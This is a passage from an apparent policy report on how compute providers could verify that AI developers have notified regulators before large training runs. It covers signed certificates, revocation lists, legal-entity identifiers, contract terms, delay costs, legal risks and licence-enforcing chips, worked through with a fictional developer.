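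The regulator signs the certificate with a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the regulator signed the certificate and that nobody has altered it since.

Suppose a fictional developer, Alder Labs, wants 10,000 H100s for 60 days, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. It files a notice with the regulator with its legal name, a company identifier, the planned computation and the expected dates.

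The regulator then issues a certificate. If developers only have to notify the regulator, its system should issue the certificate automatically when the notice arrives, so that nobody has to wait for approval. The certificate might state that Alder Labs has given notice of a run of up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and give an expiry date of 30 June. It doesn't need to include the model's name or the exact compute estimate. Sporny and colleagues recommend limiting information in this way, as with a credential that confirms somebody is over a certain age without revealing their date of birth. They also describe selective disclosure, which would let Alder Labs hold a fuller certificate and reveal only some of its fields.

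Alder Labs presents the certificate when it places the order. Anyone who obtained a copy could send it too, so the provider also sends Alder Labs a random number. Alder Labs uses its secret key to sign the number together with the certificate. The signature shows that the company named in the certificate sent it, and that the signature was made for this request. The standard also allows bearer credentials, which work for whoever has them, but they would be a poor choice here because a registered developer could pass one to an unregistered developer.

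The provider checks the regulator's signature on the certificate with a public key obtained directly from the regulator. If it took the key from the customer, a forger could supply a false certificate and a false key to match. The provider then checks the expiry date and whether the regulator has revoked the certificate.

*Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) describes a compact way to check whether a regulator has revoked a certificate. The regulator publishes a list of ones and zeros in which each certificate has a position, and a one means that the certificate has been revoked. The regulator can also publish a separate list for suspensions, which it can reverse, unlike revocations. The provider downloads the whole list, so the regulator cannot see which certificate the provider is checking. A list of the minimum length, 131,072 positions, takes up only 16 kilobytes.

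A revoked certificate does not always mean that the filing is invalid. Longley and colleagues give the example of a university that revokes a digital credential because someone has compromised the signing mechanism, even though the degree is still valid. If Alder Labs' certificate fails the check, the provider should ask for a new one before concluding that anything is wrong with the notice.

A small register could avoid revocation lists by issuing certificates that last only 14 days. The regulator would revoke a certificate by not renewing it. Alder Labs would need five certificates for its 60-day run, which is manageable if renewal is automatic. But a six-day run on newer chips could finish before its certificate expired, so this method is too slow for the fastest clusters.

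A valid signature does not show that Alder Labs told the regulator the truth. Sporny and colleagues state that verifying a credential does not establish that its claims are true. The provider can at least compare the certificate's limit with the order. If Alder Labs doubled its order to 20,000 chips, it could perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the provider should ask for a new certificate or an explanation.

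Alder Labs might also show the same certificate to two providers and buy 2 × 10^25 FLOP from each. Each order would be within the limit, but together they would exceed it. The developer might be planning a larger run than it reported, or be using one notice for two separate models. Neither provider could discover this alone, which is another reason to require a signed statement of the total compute.

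Finally, the provider records what it checked. W3C notes that the package a holder presents to a verifier is usually short-lived and not meant for long storage, but a provider may have to show years later that it made the check. It can keep the certificate's number, the order number, the time, the result and the revocation list it used, without keeping a copy of the developer's notice. Only staff who handle compliance should have access to these records, because a sales team could learn from them when each customer was training a large model.

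The regulator may not need this full system for a register of perhaps 15 developers. It could instead e-mail each developer a digitally signed PDF with the same few facts and an expiry date. The full system becomes more useful if several countries issue certificates and providers want to check them all the same way.

### Matching the certificate to the customer

Company names are unreliable for matching a certificate to an order because they change, resemble one another and lose details in translation. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code, avoids most of these problems. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system, and a company organised under any country's law can be eligible for a code. The provider would compare the code on the certificate with the code on the order, but regulators would first have to collect LEIs when developers file.

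The LEI is public, so knowing a company's code does not prove that somebody represents it. GLEIF's *vLEI Ecosystem Governance Framework* (2026) provides for digital credentials for companies and the people who act for them. It distinguishes official roles, such as chief executive, from functional ones, such as purchasing manager. GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) allows organisations that GLEIF has approved to issue, verify and revoke these credentials. These organisations must also check the identities of the company's representatives, and GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) gives examples of acceptable documents. A provider could use these credentials to confirm that Alder Labs exists and that the person signing for it has the authority to do so.

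Large groups often buy through a subsidiary. Suppose Alder Labs holds the registration but its subsidiary, Alder Compute, places the order. The two companies' codes do not match, so a provider that automatically rejects mismatches would delay a compliant customer. But if the provider accepts the order because the names are similar, an unrelated company could get its own order accepted by calling itself Alder Compute Services.

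Proof of ownership, such as an LEI record that identifies a company's parent, can show that the two Alder companies are related, but not that Alder Compute is buying chips for the run in the notice. Alder Labs might have a second subsidiary training a different model, and both subsidiaries could rely on the parent's certificate.

The standard for verifiable credentials allows the holder of a credential to differ from its subject, as when a parent keeps a child's credentials. Alder Compute could therefore present a certificate about Alder Labs, but the provider would still need evidence that Alder Labs had agreed. The simplest solution is an authorisation, signed by someone with authority to sign for Alder Labs, that names its subsidiary Alder Compute, the order, the certificate and the amount of computation. It should expire with the order or when Alder Labs sells Alder Compute.

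In the long term, it would be better for the regulator to list on the certificate every affiliate that may buy compute for the run, so that the provider does not have to interpret corporate records. The provider would still have to ask which company has the duty to register, because the company that pays for the chips may not be the one that develops the model or puts it on the market.

### Why "not found" proves little

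A customer that is missing from a register may still be compliant, as is the case under the EU, New York and Chinese rules.

Suppose a provider receives 400 large orders in a year. Forty of them require the customer to register, but in four of those cases the customer has not. If the provider supplies only customers who can prove they are registered, it fills 36 orders and holds the other 364. About 99% of the held orders are lawful, because all but four of them required no registration.

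| Orders | Duty to register? | Registered? | Result under "no proof, no supply" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Yes | Yes | Supplied |
| 4 | Yes | No | Held |
| 360 | No | No | Held |

More accurate searching would not help, because the search in this example makes no mistakes. The 360 customers have nothing to find.

The regulator could solve this by also confirming when no duty applies. The 360 customers could then obtain proof too, and only the four orders would stay on hold. If a customer's duty is not yet due, the regulator could give the deadline instead, so the provider would know when to check again.

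This would add a lot of work for the regulator, which would have to give 360 confirmations for every 40 registrations it expected. It could automate most of them with an online form where customers entered the size of the run, their revenue and where they planned to offer the model. The automatic answer would be only as reliable as what the customer entered. But the regulator would have a record to audit later, and the four unregistered customers would have to register, lie to the regulator or go without the chips.

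A "no duty applies" answer should state the facts it depends on and have an expiry date. A developer might truthfully describe a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP in March, then extend it past 10^25 in April. If the answer gave a maximum size for the run, the provider could notice when measured use was about to exceed it.

The provider could instead accept the customer's claim to be exempt. This would release the 360 lawful orders at once, but the four unregistered customers could make the same claim. The provider can test a claim about size, but it has to take the customer's word on where the customer will offer the model, who did any earlier training, and how much they did.

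Self-declaration can still reduce the number of orders the provider has to investigate. Suppose that 300 of the 360 exempt customers are exempt because they are serving users or training small models. The provider can let them start and check whether their use matches what they declared. It then has to investigate only the other 60 exempt customers and the four unregistered ones, which is 64 orders instead of 364. If one of those four falsely claimed to be training a small model, measurements should eventually expose it, but only after it had used some of the chips.

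### What the provider and the regulator would learn

A certificate shows the provider that the developer is planning a large new model, which is sensitive if the provider has its own AI laboratory. An exemption can also reveal the developer's plans. If the regulator confirms that the EU duty does not apply because the model is only for American customers, a competing provider learns where the developer intends to sell. The regulator should therefore confirm only the result unless the provider needs the reason.

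The developer could also ask a firm independent of both the developer and the provider to examine the certificate and send the provider only a pass or fail. This would hide the certificate's contents, but a pass for "has given notice of a very large run" would still reveal the run. To hide the run too, the firm would have to report only that the customer has met any duty it has, whether the customer is registered or exempt. Somebody would also have to pay for the firm's work.

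A query also gives the regulator information. If a provider asks about Alder Labs on 1 February, the regulator learns that Alder Labs is probably negotiating with that provider for a large cluster. In the invented example, a provider that asked about all 400 customers would tell the regulator about 360 companies that have no obligations to it. If the provider asks customers for certificates instead, it has nothing to send to the regulator about a customer without one.

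Checking for revocation can leak the same information, though less obviously. Longley and colleagues warn that if each credential has its own web address for status checks, the issuer can work out who is using it, when and with whom. Their long shared list prevents this when it covers many thousands of people, but it works less well for AI developers. If only 15 companies have certificates, a provider that suddenly downloads the list is probably about to supply one of them, however many empty positions the list contains.

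There are two easy remedies. The provider can download the list every day, whether or not it has an order to check. Or the developer can attach a recent copy signed by the regulator, so the provider never has to contact the regulator. The provider should reject an attached copy more than a day or so old, because a developer that had just lost its certificate would have a reason to send a list from before the loss.

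Some governments may want to know about large compute orders because this could help them find unregistered developers. If so, they should require providers to report these orders and should limit how officials can use the reports. If officials instead collected this information from status checks, customers might never know that a provider's check had also told the government about their order.

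### Chips that require a signed licence

A certificate works only if the provider checks it and acts on the result. Some researchers want to build this check into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data and instructions going in and out. The second processor could block a training run above a set size unless it had a valid digital licence signed by an authority.

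These processors could also count the total computation when a developer splits a run across several sites. Each would attach a signed record of the computation behind any result it passed on. If three clusters contributed 4, 3 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to one model, the combined record would show 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold though no cluster reached it alone. The processors could report only whether the total exceeded the limit, keeping the exact figure private. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that developers might hide computation by disguising it as training data, a problem they consider open but probably solvable.

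The licence would be time-limited, so the authority could stop a developer by refusing to renew it. A remote "stop" command would be unreliable because the chip's owner could block the message. Ansari describes one design in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP.

Petrie and colleagues suggest granting licences to developers that have passed an audit, which goes well beyond notification. A regulator could instead issue the licence automatically when a developer files. Either way, a failure in the regulator's computer system could interrupt a lawful run costing millions of dollars. Ansari considers politics the main obstacle to remote switch-offs, since many states would not let another government disable their chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several governments could share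 control, for example by requiring a majority of them to sign.

None of this is ready for use. Ansari classes licence-enforcing chips as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. He cites an estimate that a related task, metering computation on the chip, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would then need another four years to become widespread enough. If that work had begun when he wrote in April 2026, it would be complete between late 2031 and spring 2034. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and support only simpler rules.

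Simpler licensed chips could arrive sooner by building on existing features. Nvidia's H100 already contains a secret key and can check that its software carries a valid signature. A compute provider can already cut off a customer without special hardware, so licensed chips would help most where a developer owns its data centre and no outside provider can refuse it. Because that developer has physical access to the chips, the enclosure has to withstand tampering by the company the licence is meant to control.

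## What to do with the answer

A compute provider that asks a customer about registration can get one of four results: the customer has registered, it does not have to register yet, it does not have to register at all, or it appears to have missed a required registration. The provider has to know which country's law applies before it can tell which of these is the case.

### Choosing the applicable law

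The developer's head office, the data centre and the market for the finished model may be in three different places. In the EU, the duty to notify depends on where the developer plans to offer the model. China's filing rules also depend on where the audience is. New York's law depends on whether anyone develops, deploys or operates the model in the state, so using chips there could bring a run within it. Otherwise, the location of the chips, which is the only one of the three the provider knows for certain, has little effect on registration.

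Alder Labs, the fictional developer from the previous section, has its head office in San Francisco. On 1 March it leases 10,000 H100s in Texas for 60 days, starting on 1 April, to train a model it plans to release in Europe. The run will perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

The EU duty applies because Alder Labs plans to offer the model in the EU and the run is above 10^25 FLOP. The company knew this when it signed, so under the Commission's interpretation its notice is due by 15 March. No US federal registration duty is in force. The run is a fifth of New York's threshold, so it would not by itself require Alder Labs to file there, though an earlier, larger model might. China requires nothing unless the company offers a service to the Chinese public.

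The provider in Texas therefore needs to ask a Californian company about a European notice. The lease may say that Texas law governs disputes between the two companies, but that doesn't affect the duty to notify.

The provider should make the developer do most of this work. The developer can state where it has offices, where it will offer the model and which duties it believes apply, and the provider can check that statement for gaps. The provider should record a separate result for each jurisdiction, since a developer can be on New York's list and still need to notify the European Commission.

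### Responding to each result

| Result | What Alder Labs might show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | A notice for 2 × 10^25 FLOP that matches the order | Supply the chips, and ask again if the order grows |
| Duty not yet due | On 1 March, a signed statement that the notice is due by 15 March | Sign the lease, and check again before switching on |
| No duty applies | A signed statement that the model is only for American customers | Supply the chips, and require Alder Labs to report any change of plan |
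| Duty apparently missed | Nothing by 1 April | Ask why, set a short deadline, then limit or withhold the chips |

The last result needs the most care because it may have an innocent explanation. Alder Labs may have sent the notice without getting a receipt, or it may interpret the deadline differently. If the proof is ambiguous, for example because a subsidiary placed the order, the provider should ask for an explanation before treating the duty as missed.

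If Alder Labs forgot to send the notice, it can send it that afternoon, because it does not need the Commission's approval. The provider should then release the chips rather than withhold them as a penalty, because punishing the delay is the Commission's job.

A provider can also restrict access instead of refusing it. Heim and colleagues suggest slowing a customer's access or limiting certain workloads until the customer takes the required steps. The provider could let Alder Labs start training but stop it at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, unless the notice had arrived by then. That would give the company about 15 days on these chips without leaving any of them idle. The limit works only if the provider measures compute use and Alder Labs has told the truth about any earlier training.

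### When to require proof

The provider could make proof a condition of signing the lease, of starting the run, or of continuing past a fixed date. The table shows how each condition would work for Alder Labs, with a fixed date of 15 April. The last column assumes Alder Labs had leased 10,000 of the newer GB200 GPUs and used 8-bit arithmetic.

| Proof required for | Could the notice lawfully be missing? | Computation done by then, H100s | Computation done by then, GB200s |
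|---|---|---|---|
| Signing on 1 March | Yes, until 15 March | None | None |
| Starting on 1 April | No | None | None |
| Continuing past 15 April | No | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | The whole run |

A condition at signing gives the provider the most leverage, because it has not yet promised anything. But it would turn away developers that are complying with the law, and it would come too early for a contract lasting many years.

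A condition at the start fits most cases better, because the notice should be due by then and the provider can still withhold the chips without interrupting anything.

The fixed date suits a developer that did not expect to cross the threshold and learns during training that it will. On H100s, the provider could stop Alder Labs on 15 April, when the model had been trained with less than half of 10^25 FLOP. On the newer chips, the run would have finished after 12 days, so the condition would have no effect.

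Stopping a run also does more damage than delaying its start. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, suspending a user who is a project's sole owner shuts down its existing workloads and cuts off access to its resources. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they need not lose the whole run if they can still retrieve those copies. A provider that plans to enforce a fixed date should warn the customer and leave their storage accessible.

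It therefore makes sense for the compute provider to accept the developer's promise to register when they sign the contract, and to require proof of registration when the training run starts. The provider can keep the fixed date for runs whose compute estimate rises later.

### Putting the check in the contract

The lease could cover notification with three kinds of term. A condition precedent is an event that must happen before a party has to perform its obligations. If proof of notification is a condition precedent to switching on the cluster, the provider can withhold the chips without breaking the contract until it receives that proof. A warranty would be a binding promise by the developer, Alder Labs, that it has met every notification duty. A right to suspend would let the provider stop a service it has already begun to supply.

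The lease also has to specify who pays while the chips are idle. Otherwise, Alder Labs could argue that it owes nothing until the condition is met, and a customer could postpone its lease by delaying its notice.

The big cloud companies' standard terms already give them some power to act on the result of the check. Amazon Web Services (AWS) requires customers to obey all laws that apply to their use of its services. Under its June 2026 customer agreement, AWS may suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the customer is in material breach or that the use could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. The customer still owes any fees that AWS bills for the suspension period.

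Microsoft bars customers from using its online services illegally. Its Online Subscription Agreement, last updated in March 2019, lets it suspend a paying customer who breaks the terms, but only from the part of the service where suspension is necessary and only while the problem lasts. Microsoft normally gives notice first. Google can also suspend or terminate services if a customer breaks its acceptable use policy.

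None of these terms mentions AI registration. A provider relying on them would have to argue that a missing EU notice makes the use of chips in Texas unlawful. Alder Labs could reply that training is lawful and that it has only failed to send a document about a model it plans to sell elsewhere. An explicit clause would avoid that argument.

The largest customers also negotiate their own terms. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated in 2021, gives the company broad discretion to act against uses it considers improper, but its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI gives it very little discretion. The agreement requires OpenAI to obey all applicable laws, but CoreWeave may not suspend the service merely because OpenAI has broken one. It may suspend the service for reasons that include a legal order, a binding demand from a regulator, agreed outages and events beyond its control.

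Even a regulator's demand counts only if the regulator has authority over CoreWeave or its affiliates. A demand from the EU's AI Office might not qualify, since the office supervises companies that develop models. The agreement also restricts the statistics CoreWeave may collect about how the service runs. CoreWeave can record capacity utilisation, for example, but not data that would reveal OpenAI's confidential information. A classifier that detected when OpenAI was training a new model could easily break that rule.

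CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is looser but follows the same pattern. Using the service unlawfully is a breach, while the grounds for suspension are emergency maintenance, security and government demands.

These contracts suggest that a voluntary check would most affect the customers with the least bargaining power. A new developer would have to accept the provider's standard terms, while OpenAI and Meta could negotiate to have the check removed. In these contracts, OpenAI also continuously warrants that it complies with US sanctions. A warranty about registration could be written the same way, so that it stays in force as new runs begin.

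### What a delay costs

If 10,000 chips sit idle for 14 days, the loss is 3.36 million chip-hours. *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (世界新聞網, 2026) cites Silicon Data figures showing that the price of renting an H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 in August. At $3, the delay costs about $10 million, compared with $6.7 million at $2. The newer B200 rented for $5.50 to $5.80 an hour, which would make the cost $18 million to $19 million.

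Later reports give different figures for the rise, although both rely on the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and data from Ornn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the increase in the H100's price since January at 35%, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts it at 54%. If the January price was $2, the two weeks would cost $9 million to $10 million, so the estimate based on August prices still looks about right.

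Who bears this cost depends on the contract. A customer on AWS's standard terms might have to pay for chips it could not use. Under CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, fees normally stop during a suspension, so CoreWeave would lose the income. Fees would continue if CoreWeave suspended service because of a legal order or regulator's demand that resulted solely from OpenAI's own breach. The developer also loses time, which may matter more to it than the rent if a competitor is about to release a similar model.

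The provider can avoid nearly all of this by asking early. Alder Labs has a month between signing the lease and starting the run, and sending a notice should take far less. Delays become expensive when the provider first asks on the day the cluster is ready, or when a regulator is slow to confirm receipt. At $3 per chip-hour, each day of delay costs $720,000, so waiting over a long weekend for an official to return would cost more than $2 million.

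### The provider's legal exposure

A provider takes the least legal risk by refusing before it has signed anything. In the US and the EU, a company acting alone can generally choose its customers, though a dominant company has less freedom, particularly if its refusal shuts out a competitor.

After signing, the risk depends on what the contract allows. AWS's standard terms exclude liability when its services are unavailable, and generally cap its total liability at what the customer paid for the services concerned in the previous 12 months. Microsoft also excludes lost profits and limits its liability to a similar amount. A customer that lost two weeks of training to a mistaken suspension would probably recover much less than the delay cost.

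A negotiated contract can expose the provider to far greater liability. In CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, neither the cap on liability nor the exclusion of lost revenue applies to wilful misconduct. If CoreWeave suspended OpenAI over a missing notice, knowing that the contract did not permit it, a court might treat that as wilful misconduct. OpenAI could then claim for losses from a late product as well as for the idle chips.

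A provider also risks breaching confidentiality if it contacts the regulator. Under CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, even the contract's existence is confidential, and the liability cap does not cover breaches of confidentiality. CoreWeave may disclose information if the law, a court or a government body requires it, usually after warning OpenAI. That exception would not cover an unprompted message to the AI Office about a missing notice, and even asking whether OpenAI had filed might reveal confidential information. A provider should therefore get the customer's written consent before making any query, or have the customer obtain the proof itself.

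Competition law matters most if providers act together. If the three largest cloud companies agreed not to supply unregistered developers, competition authorities could treat the agreement as a collective boycott, even if the companies' motive was safety. Exchanging the names of customers they had refused would increase the legal risk, because each company would learn about its rivals' business.

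Heim and colleagues expect oversight by compute providers to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would cover few providers and only customers with very large workloads. But when there are few providers, a joint refusal does more damage, because the customer has few others to ask. Heim and colleagues leave a full analysis of the antitrust concerns to others, but note that US and UK authorities were already examining the close ties between cloud companies and AI developers.

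Providers could reduce the risk by publishing a common format for proof of registration and letting each company decide whether to require it. A law requiring all of them to demand proof would protect them much better.

### When the provider competes with its customer

A provider with its own AI laboratory could use a missing document as an excuse to delay a rival. If its own laboratory planned to release a model in May, withholding chips from Alder Labs for two weeks in April might be worth more to the provider than the $10 million in rent.

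A provider with its own AI laboratory can most easily delay a competitor unfairly when the result is "duty apparently missed", because somebody has to judge the competitor's explanation. The provider can limit that discretion by fixing the list of acceptable documents and the deadline in advance, and by applying both to its own laboratory. Staff who do not report to the laboratory should make the decision and give written reasons. A hold could also end automatically after a few days unless the regulator confirmed that a notice was overdue. This would limit the harm the provider could do to a competitor, but a developer that really had missed its duty would get its chips if the regulator was slow.

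### What a statutory duty would change

A law requiring the check would stop developers from avoiding it by choosing a domestic provider that doesn't check. It would also give providers a better defence against customers and competition authorities, because they would be doing what the law required.

The law would have to deal expressly with existing contracts. AWS may already terminate a customer's agreement immediately to comply with the law. The suspension clause in CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI mentions orders and demands directed at CoreWeave, and it is unclear whether a general statutory duty would count. CoreWeave also promises to comply with all applicable laws, so a new law could leave it with conflicting obligations. A sentence in the statute allowing providers to suspend service despite any contract would settle this.

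Legislators would also need to protect providers that make honest mistakes. US law protects banks from civil liability to customers when they report suspected crimes to the authorities. A similar rule for compute could protect a provider that checked the register, told the customer what was missing, and withheld the chips for no longer than the law allowed. It should not protect a provider that ignored valid proof of registration or applied the registration rule only to competitors.

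The provider's legal protection has to cover supplying as well as refusing. If a provider could be fined for supplying an unregistered developer but could never be sued for refusing one, it would refuse whenever it had any doubt. A provider that relied in good faith on a signed exemption should be protected even if the exemption proves false. The regulator also needs a deadline for replying, perhaps two working days, after which the provider could be free to supply.

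### Whether refusal would work

The main argument for checking before training is that it can stop a dangerous model from being built. Most other enforcement applies to finished models, which may already have been released or stolen. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare restrictions on compute to deducting income tax from wages before the worker is paid. They argue that tests of finished models cannot be the main safeguard, because nobody knows every way a model might fail.

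Their proposal goes much further than a status check. It would use chip registries, licences, export controls and hardware limits to prevent training above a set size. Under a check on notification, Alder Labs would get the chips as soon as it sent a form, however dangerous the model. Such a check stops only developers that will not register, so the argument about acting early supports the check less strongly than it supports a licence.

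Critics object that a refused customer will go elsewhere. Ansari points out that the customer could split its computing among several providers or countries. Alder Labs would still have to notify the Commission if it moved, but it would avoid the provider's check, which may be the only point at which anyone would notice that it had not done so. A developer with its own chips can avoid the check without moving.

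Concentration in the cloud industry only partly limits a developer's ability to move a run to a provider outside the scheme. A rule that covered the five largest hyperscalers would reach most of the world's AI compute, but a single provider outside the scheme could still supply 10,000 H100s, which is less than 0.2% of the compute used by the five US developers that Epoch AI tracks. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be harder to move, because finishing it in a month takes about 100,000 H100s and few sites have that many.

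Shanghai Metals Market (SMM) publishes daily reports on AI servers offered for rent in China, which give some evidence of how easily a refused customer could move. Judging by the quoted prices, the servers appear to hold eight chips each. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* mentions 256 H200 servers, or about 2,000 chips. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so these would need nearly five months to perform 10^25 FLOP. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* describes an offer half that size at 14.58 yuan (roughly $2) per chip-hour, so price alone would not deter a refused customer from moving.

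The length of the contract might deter a developer that wants only one run. Both offers were for five years, and renting the 256 servers for that long would cost about 2 billion yuan, or some $280 million. Short leases were scarce. SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that a customer seeking a three-month lease of H100s in early September found none, despite offering well above the usual price. SMM concluded that availability had become a bigger constraint than price.

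This is evidence that a refused developer can't just rent 10,000 chips in another country the next week. It isn't conclusive, because very large deals are usually private and SMM's reports cover only China. The shortage may also end. While it lasts, refusal is more effective, but a mistaken refusal is also more harmful, because a developer that has done nothing wrong can't easily find other chips.

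The other objection is that providers would become regulators whom nobody elected and whose decisions nobody can appeal. Providers already have much of this power, since AWS can end its standard agreement with a customer for any reason on 30 days' notice. Governments also require private companies in other industries to screen customers. Heim and colleagues give the example of airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases. The objection is strongest if a provider decides for itself whether a model is safe or whether an unclear legal duty applies, and much weaker if the regulator decides those questions, the provider acts on the answer, and the customer can appeal to the regulator.

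Supporters usually respond to the problem of relocation by proposing common rules across countries. Heim and colleagues consider such rules essential to their scheme, but they acknowledge that other governments may object to US companies monitoring their firms and public bodies. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global regime modelled partly on the treaties that control nuclear and chemical weapons. Such a regime would take years to negotiate and would need an independent way to check developers' computation figures, which no country has yet. Ansari notes that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on figures that developers report themselves.

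A smaller agreement among countries with large data centres could still help. Each could require its providers to accept the other countries' certificates and to apply the check at foreign subsidiaries, which the 2024 US proposal left out. The EU could also act alone by requiring developers that sell large models in Europe to train them only with providers that check registration, wherever the chips are. Alder Labs would then gain nothing by moving its run from Texas to a country without a check. But the rule would not cover developers that don't intend to sell in Europe.
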